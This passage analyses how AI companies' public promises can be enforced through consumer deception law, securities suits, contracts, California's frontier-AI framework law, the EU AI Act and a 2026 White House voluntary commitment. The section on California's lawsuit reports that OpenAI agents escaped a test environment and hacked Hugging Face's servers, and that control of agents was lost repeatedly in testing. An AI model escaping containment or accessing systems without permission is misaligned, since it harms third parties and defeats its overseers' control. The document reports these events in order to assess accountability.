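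The original figure would have been very hard to substantiate. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000, experts would have had to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucinations. A company that has not tested on that scale should not advertise the number.

Deception law also covers promises about conduct. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned it on, and that it would delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. According to the FTC, it broke both promises to many users. In 2021 the FTC made the company delete the photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with them. The FTC did not fine the company, but losing a model can cost an AI company more than a modest fine.

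EU consumer law explicitly distinguishes between vague and specific promises. Under a 2005 directive, breaking a code of conduct that a company claims to follow can count as misleading consumers, but only if the commitment "is not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified" and the breach is likely to affect consumers' decisions. The requirement that a commitment be verifiable is close to the first of the four conditions, that a promise could be shown false.

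### Claims to investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its first cases over exaggerated AI claims in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia had said that its AI used clients' personal data, such as their spending and social media activity, to help choose investments. It told SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not done this, but kept making the claim until 2023. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" but could not support the claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

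Both claims were specific enough for the SEC to act on, even without percentages, because they described facts it could check, such as whether Delphia's software used the data. A company could therefore also face action over a sentence like "a human reviews every rejected application" if nobody reviews them.

The SEC could act against the two advisers without proving that they intended to deceive. But shareholders who sue under the main US securities fraud rule must prove that a material statement was false or misleading, that the company knew this or was reckless about it, and that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

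Courts rarely enforce general ethical statements. Mark Hurd resigned as chief executive of Hewlett-Packard in 2010 after an investigation found that he had violated the company's standards of conduct. Shareholders argued that Hewlett-Packard had misled them by promoting those standards. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017, reasoning that a code of ethics expresses aspirations and does not imply that everyone always follows it. An AI company could use the same argument to defend its published principles.

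Massey Energy, a coal company, promoted its safety record using a figure for working time lost to injuries. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, shareholders sued, alleging that this figure and other statements about safety were false. A judge let the case proceed in 2012, and Massey's new owner later agreed to pay $265 million to settle it.

These rules matter more to AI developers as they sell shares to the public. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic's initial public offering prospectus warned that the company may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". People who buy shares in a public offering can generally sue over a material misstatement in the registration documents without proving that the company intended it. A statement about safety therefore carries more legal risk in those documents than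 in a blog post.

### Promises in contracts

A customer can also make a promise binding by writing it into the contract. To enforce it, the customer has to prove that the supplier agreed to the term and broke it, and usually that the breach caused a loss, but not that anyone was deceived. The hiring tool vendor discussed earlier could agree to refund a fifth of its fee if the tool's shortlisting rates for qualified men and qualified women differed by more than five percentage points. A supplier's published principles are seldom part of the contract, and its standard terms often disclaim any guarantee of accuracy.

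Contracts protect the customer better than they protect other people. An applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects has no contract with the vendor and usually can't enforce its terms. The employer could, but it may not want to draw attention to a biased tool it has been using.

Governments are unusually powerful customers. A US executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It also required contracts to charge the vendor for removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke its terms. An untruthful model could therefore cost its vendor money, but "truth-seeking" is hardly more precise than the words in most company principles. Unless the contract names a test, the agency and the vendor will have to argue about what the term means.

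Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes false claims to get paid by the federal government can owe three times the government's loss. The Justice Department already uses this law to enforce promises about cybersecurity. Pennsylvania State University, for example, paid $1.25 million in 2024 to settle allegations that it had not met security requirements in defence and space contracts.

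### The 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI

Several states are trying to hold OpenAI to broader statements about safety. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The complaint has ten counts and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Four counts allege deceptive or unfair trade practices, and the others include negligence and product liability. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI released a product that encourages self-harm and violence "while falsely assuring users it was safe".

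California sued OpenAI on 16 November over an incident in July, when the company's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users.

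California's complaint describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

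The two states will have to answer the puffery defence, because "safe" is much vaguer than "98% accurate". Their best argument is that a general assurance can mislead people if the company knows specific facts that contradict it. A court might accept this argument for an assurance that OpenAI closely monitored its tests, but reject it for a statement that OpenAI cared about safety. OpenAI replies that California is singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also says that since the attack it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

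The possible penalty in California depends heavily on how the court counts violations. The state seeks $2,500 for each one under its Unfair Competition Law, along with OpenAI's profits from the practices and an order to change them. If the court counted one violation for each of 100,000 users, the maximum would be $250 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty, based on $1,250 per violation, against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants.

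A lawsuit can also uncover evidence that a company would not publish. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, but according to the complaint, the company sent back mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. Now that the state has sued, it can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce more.

On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a private lawsuit over the same attack. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes passages from the complaint that cite section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code to rule out the defence that the agents acted autonomously. Duball, who calls the suit a class action, reports, citing Wired, that it uses California's new law on safety frameworks for this purpose. Both laws took effect on 1 January 2026, which may be why the suit is easy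 to mistake for a test of the framework law.

The suit's main claim is that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by "knowingly and without permission" accessing Hugging Face's systems. Knowledge could be hard to prove, because ruling out the autonomy defence does not establish that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The computer crime claim is based on OpenAI's conduct and does not depend on anything the company promised.

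### California's law on safety frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies most strictly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must write, publish, and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, although the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

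The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to write a framework, implement it, and give the EU's AI Office access to it.

| | California's Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
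| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Generally those trained with more than 10^25 operations |
| Who sees the framework | The public | The AI Office; the public gets a summary only where necessary |
| Who enforces it | The state attorney general | The European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
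| When enforcement could begin | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026; the duties began a year earlier |

The maximum EU fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is small for a company that size, but its law makes it easier for outsiders to check a company's promises, because anyone can compare the published framework with what the company does.

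Signing the EU code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign. Signing gives a developer a simpler way to show that it complies, and the Commission can take its commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. Developers that don't sign must show compliance by other means. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

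An early dispute in California showed that whether a company has broken the law can depend on how its framework is worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the new law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any model with that rating. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods.

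Before 2026, this would have been only an argument about whether OpenAI had kept its word. Under the new law, the attorney general could ask a court to decide it. Bonta sued OpenAI over safety in November, but the claims Stanciuc reports, public nuisance and unfair competition, are both based on older law. Those claims can cover many statements and much conduct that a published framework does not, and they carry larger possible penalties.

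California's Act is also narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its framework duties therefore don't help anyone enforce a promise to ensure fairness in hiring or to limit false answers. The EU code's safety chapter likewise focuses on severe risks. To enforce most of the promises in a corporate ethics framework, outsiders still have to rely on deception law, contracts, and laws about particular uses of AI.

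### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The newest major set of voluntary promises in the United States includes dates but no penalties. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The leaders were Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia) and Elon Musk (xAI, SpaceXAI or SpaceX, depending on the report).

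The text, much of which appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, commits each company to four things:

1. Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models do not hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
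2. An internal team with the power to ensure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball notes that the government announced no way to enforce it, and that Trump didn't include the FTC when he listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. The omission may not mean much, since Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made FTC chairman in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force overseeing the agreement.

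The original text had no deadlines, but the task force and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines.

| Deadline | Promise | Could an outsider show that a company broke it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Hardly. A company could give the name to staff it already has. |
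| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if companies have to name the auditor. |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes. Anyone can see whether there was an announcement, though it could be vague. |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only with access to the standards, and the company decides what counts as the minimum. |
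| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | No. A company that aimed to hold the meeting and didn't has still kept this promise. |

The agreement thus partly meets the first condition, and does so better than most of the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. It does worse on the second condition, that outsiders can see the evidence. The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's board, and the four points do not require anyone to publish the reports. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and have no findings for years.

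The best part of the agreement is its promise of an outside auditor, which addresses the third condition, an independent judge. But the company chooses the auditor, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a company intends its controls to catch only the most obvious attacks, an auditor could truthfully report that they are operating as intended. Congressman Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). This would help the agreement meet the second and third conditions, because the agency could question the auditor and compare the six companies.

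The fourth condition is that breaking the promise has consequences, and the agreement states none. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's October warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reports that, after the December meeting, it was still unknown what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

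Ordinary law could penalize a company in some cases. If a company told customers that it had hired an auditor when it had not, the FTC or a state could treat that false statement of fact as deception. A company that promised to hire an auditor, missed the deadline and admitted it would face much less legal risk. Regulators would probably have to show that it never intended to keep its promise, or that it kept advertising the promise after abandoning it.

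Supporters see the agreement as a reasonable start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. Zuckerberg also described it as a start. The one-page text can be useful if laws build on it, and draft state and federal rules already include its demands for internal controls and outside auditors. In September, California became the first state to pass a law on audit standards, The News International reports.

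David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has argued that existing law would punish companies that neglect security. Safety advocates reply that such laws apply only after the damage is done. Both points are correct, but the second matters more for the risks this agreement covers. A large penalty can deter a company from marketing a faulty text detector, but it would do little for the victims of a biological attack, and the company might not have enough money to compensate them.

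### Does liability make promises vaguer?

Legal enforcement can discourage companies from making specific promises. Workado and Pieces got into trouble for specific figures, and a rival that advertised "industry-leading accuracy" would probably have been left alone. The Hewlett-Packard ruling likewise protects companies that keep their ethical statements general. Saying nothing can be even safer, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that shareholders can't sue over an omission under a central part of the main securities fraud rule unless it makes something the company did say misleading. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise an AI company to remove every figure from its principles.

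This objection has some force, but a company can also respond to liability by promising a looser number. Suppose a vendor's tests suggest that its model gives false answers to about 4% of questions, with some variation from year to year. It could publish one of three statements:

| Statement | Chance of a breach in a year | Expected penalty, at $1 million per breach |
|---|---|---|
| "No more than 4% false answers" | 50% | $500,000 |
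| "No more than 6% false answers" | 2% | $20,000 |
| "Highly accurate" | About zero | About zero |

If publishing either figure brings in $300,000 of extra profit a year, the vendor will do best by promising 6%. That promise is less ambitious than the vendor's test results suggest, but customers can still check it. If customers don't care about figures, the vendor will choose "highly accurate". The numbers are invented, but they show that the effect of liability depends on whether buyers reward precision. A hospital might insist on a figure, while most users of a free chatbot will not.

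A company that has tested its product properly and describes the test accurately also takes a fairly small risk by advertising the results. The orders against Workado and Pieces still allow both companies to advertise figures they can support, and neither paid a fine.

Another reply is that governments can require disclosure, so that companies cannot choose to say nothing. California's Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. But each developer still writes its own framework, and it now has a legal reason to write "we may consider" where it might once have written "we will". It can also weaken the text later if it publishes its reasons. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that loose wording could be a useful defence.

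Required disclosure works better against vagueness when the law also specifies what to measure. New York City's law on hiring tools requires employers to post particular ratios, although it leaves them too much freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. A similar law could require developers to publish their models' results each year on a named test of factual accuracy, including right and wrong answers.

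The penalty should then be for publishing a false result, not a bad one. Financial reporting already works this way. A public company can lose money legally, but it must report its losses. An AI developer under such a rule would have no legal reason to be vague, and customers could decide for themselves whether a 15% error rate was acceptable. The regulator would have to choose the test and update it as models improved or learned the answers. It would also have to choose among fairness metrics that can't all be satisfied at once, a decision companies now mostly make in private.
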